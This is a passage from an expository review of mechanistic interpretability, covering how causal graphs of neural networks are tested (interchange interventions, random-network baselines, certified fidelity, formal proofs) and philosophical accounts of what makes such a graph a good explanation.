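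They then trained maps that made a carry change the answer by some other amount, such as 3 or 7. This worked for every whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7. If the same procedure can make the carry worth any of these amounts, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries tens.

For the third check, the researchers mapped the subspace by moving the activations for test prompts to points all over the plane and recording how the output changed. For comparison, they did the same for a variable that the model does use, the number of the subject in ordinary verb agreement. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. Prompts with and without a carry, however, both lay in a region where the answer did not change. The two groups were separated along one diagonal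 of the plane, while the answer changed along the other.

None of these checks is conclusive. Other components may compensate for a removed subspace, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the subspace was unused. Removal cannot test the gender rule, because the model does not follow that rule. Perpendicular directions suggest that two quantities are unrelated, but the directions for unrelated quantities need not be perpendicular. The paper also has no general definition of when two directions operate independently. It relies on judgments, such as that gender is unrelated to verb number in English, which are harder to make for an unfamiliar task.

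The experiment shows that this particular variable probably misdescribes Llama, even though its IIA would have been high enough to pass in many studies. The results don't rule out a carry variable altogether, since Llama may store one nonlinearly.

### Thousands of graphs for one small network

Even after a parasite feature is removed, several other graphs might fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could single out its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of a network are identifiable in this sense. It uses networks so small that the candidate explanations can be listed and tested one by one.

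Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs, a and b, is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates. The same unit often has several possible interpretations. For example, a unit that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it represents "a and b" if only 2 counts as true, and "a or b" if 1 and 2 both do. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

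Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. The researchers tried two, and both matched the network with an IIA of 100 percent. One checks whether a or b is 1 and whether they are not both 1. The other checks for "a without b" and for "b without a", and answers 1 if it finds either. Across the two algorithms, 159 different placements in the network's units reached 100 percent.

Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect placement. The true numbers are higher because the search skipped the densest circuits.

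Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. That gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same units, but they are also vastly larger. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can be extended to a circuit for the whole network by keeping everything before it.

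These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. The study counts the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but both may be correct if the network contains two copies of a mechanism. A network with only two inputs, each 0 or 1, also allows very few experiments, so many hypotheses fit the results. But the two algorithms describe different steps, and a perfect score on the standard test could not distinguish between them.

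### Which interventions would decide?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example that shows what sort of evidence could help. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, we set the nodes outside it to 0.

| | Errors on ordinary inputs | Output if X = 0 and we set A to 1 | Output if X = 0 and we set B to 1 |
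|---|---|---|---|
| Network | | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | none | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | none | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | none | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the only correct one, which contains both A and B, and doesn't settle which of the other two to pick, because A and B are interchangeable. Setting A and B separately rules out every circuit except the correct one.

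The natural remedy is to test more interventions, since adding them can only reduce the number of graphs that fit perfectly. We could see in advance which interventions to add in this example, but backup pathways in a large network may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that passive observation cannot replace such experiments. Suppose two candidate graphs fit everything we have observed but disagree with each other on 30 percent of possible interventions. Any graph we choose must disagree with at least one of them on at least 15 percent of interventions. Either candidate could be correct, and we cannot determine which by collecting more observations of the same kind.

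Researchers demonstrated this with images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit is less than 5, it selects the left of the other two digits; otherwise it selects the right. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small digits were close to green. Image networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based rule 26 percent of the time, because they had learned to rely on colour.

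To find out what a network reads, Khanzadeh and colleagues start with all the candidate graphs that fit the observed images. They run the least demanding intervention on which two candidates disagree, discard the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly, and repeat. They stop when the remaining candidates' predictions differ by no more than a small tolerance under every permitted intervention. Several graphs may remain, including the correct one if it was among the original candidates. With colour changes of up to half the scale from green to red, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. They then checked the remaining graphs against every permitted intervention. The predictions were right in all 1,728 runs where the correct graph was among the original candidates.

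The guarantee fails if the correct graph is missing from the list. In three networks, the researchers built a second route for information about the pointer digit, so changing the unit that supposedly represented the pointer had no effect. Every candidate graph assumed that this unit mattered, so testing it would not have helped the method choose between them. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and larger changes to the images, 97 percent of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 69 percent of these false guarantees. Researchers therefore need to include some tests for which all the candidate graphs predict the same result.

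The method also had an unusual advantage because each digit was represented in only one known unit. In a language model, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment map, which could itself contain a parasite feature.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the task. Because it tested thousands of measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons, some were bound to look significant by chance.

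*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for AI research: run the whole analysis on networks with random weights and see how often it succeeds there. If B is the number of random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

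The researchers applied this test to probes that judge the sentiment of film reviews from the activations in each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none of the results was statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. A random network still preserves much of the information in its input words, and a probe can use that information even if training contributed nothing.

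The test also works with other scores, including IIA and circuit faithfulness. The baseline doesn't need completely random weights. A researcher might instead shuffle the labels, randomise one block of layers, or use an earlier checkpoint from training. Each baseline rules out a different explanation of the score.

A random network is probably the wrong baseline for parasite features, because they exploit directions the trained network has learned. The false carry might well beat every random network. A more informative test keeps the trained network and replaces the hypothesis with an absurd one, as the researchers did when they gave the carry a value of 7. Random baselines also don't help researchers choose between graphs that all beat them, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well.

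### Treating equivalent interpretations as one

Some of the surviving graphs may differ only in notation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule, graphs that merely swap the labels "true" and "false" count as one.

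Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. For each of two networks, they create variants by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. The equivalence score is near 1 if each happens about half the time, meaning the two networks are hard to tell apart, and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

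They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored only 0.01.

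On the task about Mary and John, models resembled others in their own family more than those in the other family, with scores averaging 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also share training data and a design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also needs a circuit to begin with, so any doubt about which circuit is correct applies to its results too. And it can show that two networks work alike without showing how either one works.

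### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that nobody needs a single correct graph, a view that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers sympathetically. By this standard, an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and control a network, even if another explanation exists. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

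The comparison with physics holds only for graphs that also predict the same experimental results. The A-only and B-only circuits predict different ones. Someone who believed in the A-only circuit would expect the output to stop responding to X when A is disabled, but B would keep it responding. The shape and colour explanations of the image networks predict the same answer for every training picture, but different answers when someone changes a digit's colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method can keep several graphs, provided that they predict the same result for every permitted intervention.

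*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that people may choose different questions about a network, and that these questions can have different best explanations. Once they have fixed the question, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error, the quality of each answer is objective. Justifying the belief that a network runs one true algorithm takes even more evidence, enough to rule out every rival.

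Whether the false carry in Llama passes depends on its intended use. Researchers can use it to lower the answer to 27 + 64 by ten, but if they delete the subspace to stop the model from carrying, the model still answers 91.

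## On which inputs does a tested graph hold?

A test supports a graph only for the kinds of inputs and interventions it samples, and even a complete proof covers only a stated range. The hand-built network that judges whether two pairs are both the same or both different is an example. Its graph correctly predicts every interchange intervention when the inputs are zeros and ones, but its predictions can be wrong for larger numbers.

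The network's output depends on d1 and d2, the sizes of the differences within the two pairs:

y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2).

Zero means yes and a positive output means no. For the input (1000,0,1,0), d1 is 1000 and d2 is 1, so

y = 999 − 990 − 0.99 = 8.01,

and the network answers no. Neither pair matches, so the graph answers yes.

When d1 is the larger difference, the sum inside the ReLU simplifies to 0.01·d1 − 1.99·d2, which is positive only if d1 is more than 199 times d2. The graph therefore fails whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. It is still exact if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, but if 200 is allowed, it fails on (200,0,1,0), which gives an output of 0.01. We can find this boundary only because we have a short formula for the whole network, which nobody has for a large trained network.

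### The next input

If a graph of a network passes every possible test on n inputs, nothing follows about input n + 1 without further assumptions. Suppose the inputs are numbered and a second network receives each input's number along with the input. It works exactly like the first network through input n, then adds 1 to its answer on every later input. No test on the first n inputs can distinguish the two networks, but the graph is wrong about the second one at input n + 1.

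A causal graph can pass every test on one set of inputs and still be wrong on others. For example, a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, might copy x1 to a hidden unit and from there to the output, and never use x2. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, a graph in which x2 determines the hidden unit, and the hidden unit determines the output, passes every test on these data, including tests that force the hidden unit to a new value. The mistake appears only when x1 and x2 differ. On the input (1,0), the graph predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

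We could attach a condition to the graph, such as "valid when x1 = x2". Such conditions are often reasonable, because networks learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive and fail on inputs designed to break them. But the condition corrects only the graph's predictions, not its account of what causes the output. Even when the inputs are equal, the output comes from x1, and changing x2 alone would not affect it.

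Several assumptions could justify applying the graph to untested inputs. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, we can estimate how often the graph is right, though not whether it is right about a particular input. If the outputs of the network and the graph can't change much between nearby inputs, a test on one input is some evidence about the inputs near it. The network's structure may also guarantee that testing a few inputs is enough to determine whether the graph holds on all the others, as it did when the inputs were zeros and ones. Researchers have to justify each assumption for the network they are studying, and the assumption about distribution fails as soon as the network receives a new kind of input.

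### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To simplify a model, they took the vectors its second attention layer compares to compute attention weights, and kept only the directions in which these vary most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

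Another simplification, which made the attention layer attend only to the highest-scoring token, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on new patterns, but did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't guarantee a match on another.

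The researchers also trained larger models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was larger for tasks that need precise copying. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head, which seemed to be an induction head, reduced agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and as little as 61 percent on another language.

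One possible cause is that a feature can matter for unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation in the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which the activations varied most preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

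Rewording a sentence can change an explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models to compare the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. After they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap at the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and feature type. At 0.27, the two lists share eight or nine of their 20 features. After a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.05 and 0.38. Some of this difference may reflect real changes in the model, since GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21 percent of the single-word changes.

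### Separating the inputs a graph explains

When a graph fits only some inputs, researchers can try to find out which. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start with inputs that the network answers correctly and a proposed location for one variable. They try every swap between pairs of inputs and link two inputs if the graph predicts the result in both directions. They then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

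They first tested this on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple comparisons between tokens, each true half the time. At one location, the hypothesis that the network stores its final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The explanation they found is that the location tracks only r. We can work out what IIA to expect in that case:

| "p and q" in the base | "p and q" in the source | Share of swaps | Hypothesis predicts the output |
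|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | always |
| true | true | 1/16 | always |
| false | true | 3/16 | half the time |
| true | false | 3/16 | half the time |

The total is 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured score. The method split the inputs into two groups according to whether "p and q" was true, which showed that the hypothesis lacked this variable. Li and colleagues then looked for "p and q" in the network, repeated the procedure, and found that p was a separate variable too. The results also ruled out another algorithm that gives the same answers, "(p or r) and (q or r)".

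In the second task, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and badly for the six in between. On new prompts, a classifier that used only the position selected a group with an IIA of 90 percent. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features selected a group with an IIA of 98 percent, but a condition based on position is easier for a person to check.

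The third result is less convincing. The researchers looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that stores the language spoken in a city, and its IIA on new examples was only 14.3 percent. The method found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 percent. But swapping the language between two cities in the same group should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would score just as well. Researchers should check that some swaps within a group are supposed to change the answer before calling that group well explained.

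The classifiers were also trained and tested on the same kinds of prompts, so they can show where a graph fits among those prompts, but not whether it fits other kinds.

### What a certified average covers

Certified interventional fidelity, the method Asiaee proposes, adds a margin of error to a graph's average score. If F is the true average over the declared distributions of inputs and interventions, and F̂ is the average in n random tests, then in the simplest version

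|F̂ − F| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes about 740 tests and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

This formula is valid only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses wider intervals that hold for every n at once, so the researcher can stop at any time. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they give those results less weight in the average.

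One experiment simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 most variable units in a layer of 512. Each intervention swapped a random selection of the units that remained. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the estimated fidelity was 0.99, and 252 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 0.95. When the chance was 50 percent, the estimate for the same simplified network was 0.69.

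An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose we give the hand-built network four numbers drawn at random from a continuous range. One difference is then more than 199 times the other on about one in 150 inputs. The graph is wrong about every such input, yet its fidelity is above 99 percent. A random sample of 100 inputs would contain none of them about half the time.

If n random tests reveal no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a graph fails on fewer than one input in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Asiaee also points out that the method estimates a chosen score but can't show that the graph captures the right causal structure, so a parasite feature could have a certified IIA.

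### Proofs for every input in a range

Proofs can rule out rare failures within a range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits using a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous region. They use the verifier to try to prove that the network and the circuit, given the same input from that region, never differ in output by more than a set tolerance. Starting with the whole network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

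For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only sampled inputs. The table shows how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small region around the images. Every circuit from the search with proofs did.

| Image task | Circuits from sampling that held throughout the region | Average size with sampling | Average size with proofs | Average time with proofs |
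|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proofs required only slightly larger circuits, but each search with sampling took less than a second on average. The proofs cover slightly altered versions of particular images, not new images, and the networks are small.

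Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove results about all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so running a model on every one is feasible but takes a lot of compute. The researchers wanted shorter proofs based on an explanation of how the models work. They explain that the model attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to.

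One proof checks the model only on sequences with at most three different numbers. It covers sequences of four different numbers with a theorem, derived from the model's design, that the model must be right on each such sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
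|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A guarantee of 95.3 percent means that the model answers at least that share of all sequences correctly. An estimate from a sample can be too high if the sample misses failures, but the guarantee avoids this error because it covers every sequence. It is still an average, though, and the proof does not show whether the model is right on the remaining 4.7 percent.

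Researchers can also use the guarantee to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of about the same length, models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses the same idea to compare explanations of networks trained on an algebraic task. The paper's explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than the earlier ones.

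Small errors are the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

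Later research has tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for several layers at once. The method gives useful limits for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, where the errors are too large. Much of the error in the MLP layers comes from features that affect the same neuron. When only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, a crosscoder trained to reduce this overlap preserved about 60 percent of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary crosscoder.

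Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from GPT-2 at one layer when words are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were looser for later layers. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for verification reduced its bound by about 90 percent, but the proof guaranteed only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20. A proof for the whole model would require the range proved for each layer to include everything the previous layer could send it. At the retrained layer, that range was still about five times too small.

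## What makes an accurate graph a good explanation?

A network is a perfect causal abstraction of itself, but its weights and activations don't help anyone understand its behavior. So accuracy alone doesn't make a graph a good explanation. The graph also has to leave out the right details, and philosophers of science disagree about which details those are.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this limiting case the straightforward explanation. It is the complete record of a network's computation on one input. For example, the hand-built network judges whether two pairs are both the same or both different. On the input (1,1,1,0), its first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 1 and 0, its second holds 0, 1, 0 and 1, and its output is 0.01, which means no. This record proves that the network gives that output, but it compresses nothing, and every other input needs its own record.

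Nobody could even read the record for a language model. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate that a person reading English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years to read.

A graph can also be accurate but explain too little. Suppose our graph of the hand-built network has one intermediate variable, "the answer will be no", which we place in the second hidden layer. Replacing that whole layer's activations with those from a source input always produces the source's answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent. But the graph doesn't show how the network reached the answer. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020) discusses why people prefer explanations between these extremes.

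The earlier graph of this network, in which B1 and B2 record whether each pair matches, lies between them. Each of the main philosophical accounts gives a different reason to prefer or doubt it.

### What if things had been different?

For interventionists such as the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows what would have to change for the outcome to change. Blanchard sets out Woodward's minimum conditions. The explanation must correctly state the actual value of some variable X and give a correct rule for how the outcome would respond to interventions on X. At least one of those interventions must change the outcome.

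The graph meets these conditions. On (1,1,1,0), changing B1 from "same" to "different" changes the network's answer from no to yes. We can therefore explain the original answer by saying that the first pair matched and the second did not.

The weights also meet the conditions, and they cover more interventions than the graph does. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, adopts the common view that one generalisation explains more than another if it answers a wider range of what-if questions. The weights explain more by that measure, because they give the right output even when an experimenter sets both h1 and h2 to 1, a case where the graph gives the wrong output, so interventionists need another reason to prefer the graph.

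### The pigeon that pecks at red

One candidate is proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. A proportional cause contains enough detail to account for the effect, but no more. For example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets pecks at a scarlet one. "The target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

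Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, says an explanation can fall short by being false about what an intervention would do or by omitting something it should include. For example, the pigeon Sophie pecks at targets of any shade of red but ignores blue ones. "She pecked because the target was coloured" is false about interventions, since she would not peck if the target were changed to blue. "She pecked because it was scarlet" omits that other shades of red would also make her peck.

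Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that this principle favors explanations that are too broad. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her or offered her food. "She saw red, was tickled or was offered food" then covers more of the circumstances in which she pecks, so by this principle it should be the best explanation. Blanchard replies that an explanation should identify which factor we could have changed to get a different outcome, and the long list obscures which one that is.

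The same three levels exist in the network.

| Why the network answered no to (1,1,1,0) | Matching claim about Sophie | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| h3 was 1 and h4 was 0 | The target was scarlet | Omits that 0 and 1 would have had the same effect |
| The first pair matched and the second did not | The target was red | Neither of these |
| The input was one of those that get a no | She saw red, was tickled or was offered food | Does not identify what to change |

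Proportionality gives a good reason to reject the top and bottom rows, but it may not rule out the weights. Instead of citing "red", an explanation could list every shade and mark whether Sophie pecks at it or ignores it. That list would contain no false claims and omit nothing. Woodward once ranked it below "red" because it separates shades that have the same effect. He dropped the requirement not to separate them after Shapiro and Sober pointed out that if X = 3 and X = 22 both make Y equal to 6, it is still perfectly reasonable to say that Y is 6 because X is 3. Blanchard reports that Woodward now sees no deep reason to prefer either "red" or the list, though Blanchard is not fully convinced.

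A network's weights resemble the list of shades. If Woodward's revised view is right, we need another reason to prefer a small graph, such as how much a person can read or how well the graph holds under change.

### Details that stop mattering

*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) adds two considerations, stability and conditional irrelevance. A causal relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change.

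The network's own weights can serve as the background. Suppose we replace the 0.99 in its output formula with another number, c. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the graph stays exact for any c that is at least 0 and less than 1. Further training could change c considerably within this range without making the graph wrong, but any change would make a record of the network's numbers out of date.

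A graph that stays accurate under one change may fail under another. With c at 0.9, the graph is still exact for zeros and ones, but for larger numbers it fails when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 19 times the other. Before c changed, the threshold was 199 times.

Some evidence from real networks suggests that algorithms are more stable than the components that carry them out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes, although its components changed. A graph of the algorithm would then stay useful longer than a list of attention heads.

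A detail is conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference once the higher-level facts are fixed. On (1,1,1,0), h3 matters because setting it to 0 changes the answer to yes. But if we know that the second pair differs, it doesn't matter whether h3 or h4 registered the difference. *Autonomy generalised* adds that such irrelevance can be partial. If the inputs can be any numbers, the size of a difference still matters even when we know there is one.

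This is the most precise philosophical account of what a graph may leave out, and it closely resembles causal abstraction's condition for merging values. It allows researchers to drop a detail but doesn't require them to.

### Does every variable need a part?

Mechanists hold that we explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The graph meets this condition because B1 maps onto h1 and h2, and B2 onto h3 and h4, whereas a table of inputs and outputs does not meet it, however accurate the table is.

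Interventionists and mechanists can disagree about a circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe. It has two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair of inputs matches, but nothing depends on it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can calculate this from D1 and D2, because the second pair matches exactly when they have the same value.

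When the alignment map includes that calculation, the circuit implements the usual algorithm with B1 and B2. To force "the first pair matches", an experimenter must fix D1 and give D2 a new rule that checks only the second pair. The circuit then responds as the graph predicts, which satisfies a strict interventionist. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this counts as implementation but doubt that we would want to explain the circuit's success this way. Mechanists have a straightforward reason to share that doubt, since no part of the circuit plays the role of B2.

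A part must also have the role that the graph gives it. Hu and colleagues use an experiment on zebra finches to distinguish this from making a difference to the behavior. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so its immediate effect did not show what the region itself contributes.

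Mechanists disagree with others about how much detail an explanation should include. According to *Dynamical Models and Explanation* (Ross, 2015), Kaplan and Craver also hold that models explain better as they include more relevant detail. For the hand-built network, a graph with B1 and B2, a graph with all four first-layer units and the full network all map onto real parts, so the mapping requirement gives no reason to prefer one of them. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) calls the mechanist framework plausible but incomplete because it lacks explanatory constraints. The right amount of detail depends largely on what "relevant" means, and conditional irrelevance would be one way to define it.

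Ross rejects both of Kaplan and Craver's claims and appeals to highly idealised models, which can explain why physically different systems behave alike. They do this by leaving out the details in which the systems differ. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) likewise defends non-mechanistic models of capacities such as recognising objects.

The same work distinguishes models on two scales, following Craver. One scale runs from how a system could possibly work to how it actually works, and the other runs from sketches to complete descriptions. Before anyone intervenes on the network, the graph with B1 and B2 shows only how the network could work. After the swaps succeed, we have good evidence that the graph shows how the network does work, but the graph is still incomplete because it leaves out the second hidden layer.

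### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, but it helps us understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that false assumptions can help by making a causal pattern easier to see.

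Will Fleisher applies this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He argues that a simplified model of an opaque system may give real understanding, as other idealised models do. This is his reply to critics who object that such a model is not faithful to the system. If he is right, we could use the graph with B1 and B2 to explain a trained network that it matches only approximately.

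An idealisation still needs evidence. Physicists trust the ideal gas law partly because they know that it fails at high pressures. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from opaque models is missing evidence linking the model to its subject, not the model's complexity. The same standard is reasonable for a graph of a network. A readable graph that nobody has tested by intervention lacks that evidence, even if it is called an idealisation.

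Unlike Potochnik, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations aim at truth, and they value simplicity because they think simple explanations are more likely to be true. Defenders of idealisation think a simple graph can be worth having even when everyone knows it is false.

### Ninety percent or ninety-nine?

Suppose a trained network compares pairs drawn at random from six shapes and makes one systematic mistake, which is to treat a circle and an oval as the same. This affects 2 of the 36 ordered pairs, or 1 in 18. The network's answer differs from the graph's prediction when exactly one of its two pairs is affected, so the share of mismatches is

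2 · (1/18) · (17/18) ≈ 0.105.

The simple graph is therefore right about 90 percent of the time. Adding the circle and oval to the rules for B1 and B2 makes the graph exact, or 99 percent accurate if the network also has some rarer quirk.

Anyone who judges an explanation by how many what-if questions it lets them answer correctly will prefer the graph with the exception. Mechanists also have reason to prefer it if the exception is a relevant detail of how the network compares shapes. The simple graph may be more stable, though, since further training could remove the mistake. A defender of idealisation would say the choice depends on what the graph is for. The simple graph is better for understanding how the network generally handles the task, but worse for finding inputs on which it will fail.

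How good the explanation is also depends heavily on what the remaining 10 percent of cases are. They could be noise, errors by the network, or caused by another mechanism. Since a trained network's rules are fixed, "noise" here can only mean many small influences with no pattern worth describing. Intervening on the mismatched cases helps distinguish these possibilities.

| Remaining cases | Where they occur | Result of forcing B1 and B2 to their correct values |
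|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered, with no short description | No consistent pattern |
| Errors in the variables | Where the network confuses particular shapes | The answer becomes correct |
| Another mechanism | Where a different route determines the answer | Little or no change |

We can call the mismatches errors only if we give priority to the simpler graph. Geiger, Harding and Icard use an account of representation on which a part of a network can represent "same" only if it could also misrepresent it. If B1's rule includes the exception, B1 is never wrong, so on this account it does not represent "same".

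By their own definition, however, the network strictly implements the graph with the exception. They suggest that the simple graph could still be preferable if the larger system treats the wrong answer as a mistake and tends to correct it, because the simple graph would then describe an ideal towards which the network is moving. Researchers could look for this tendency by training the network further.

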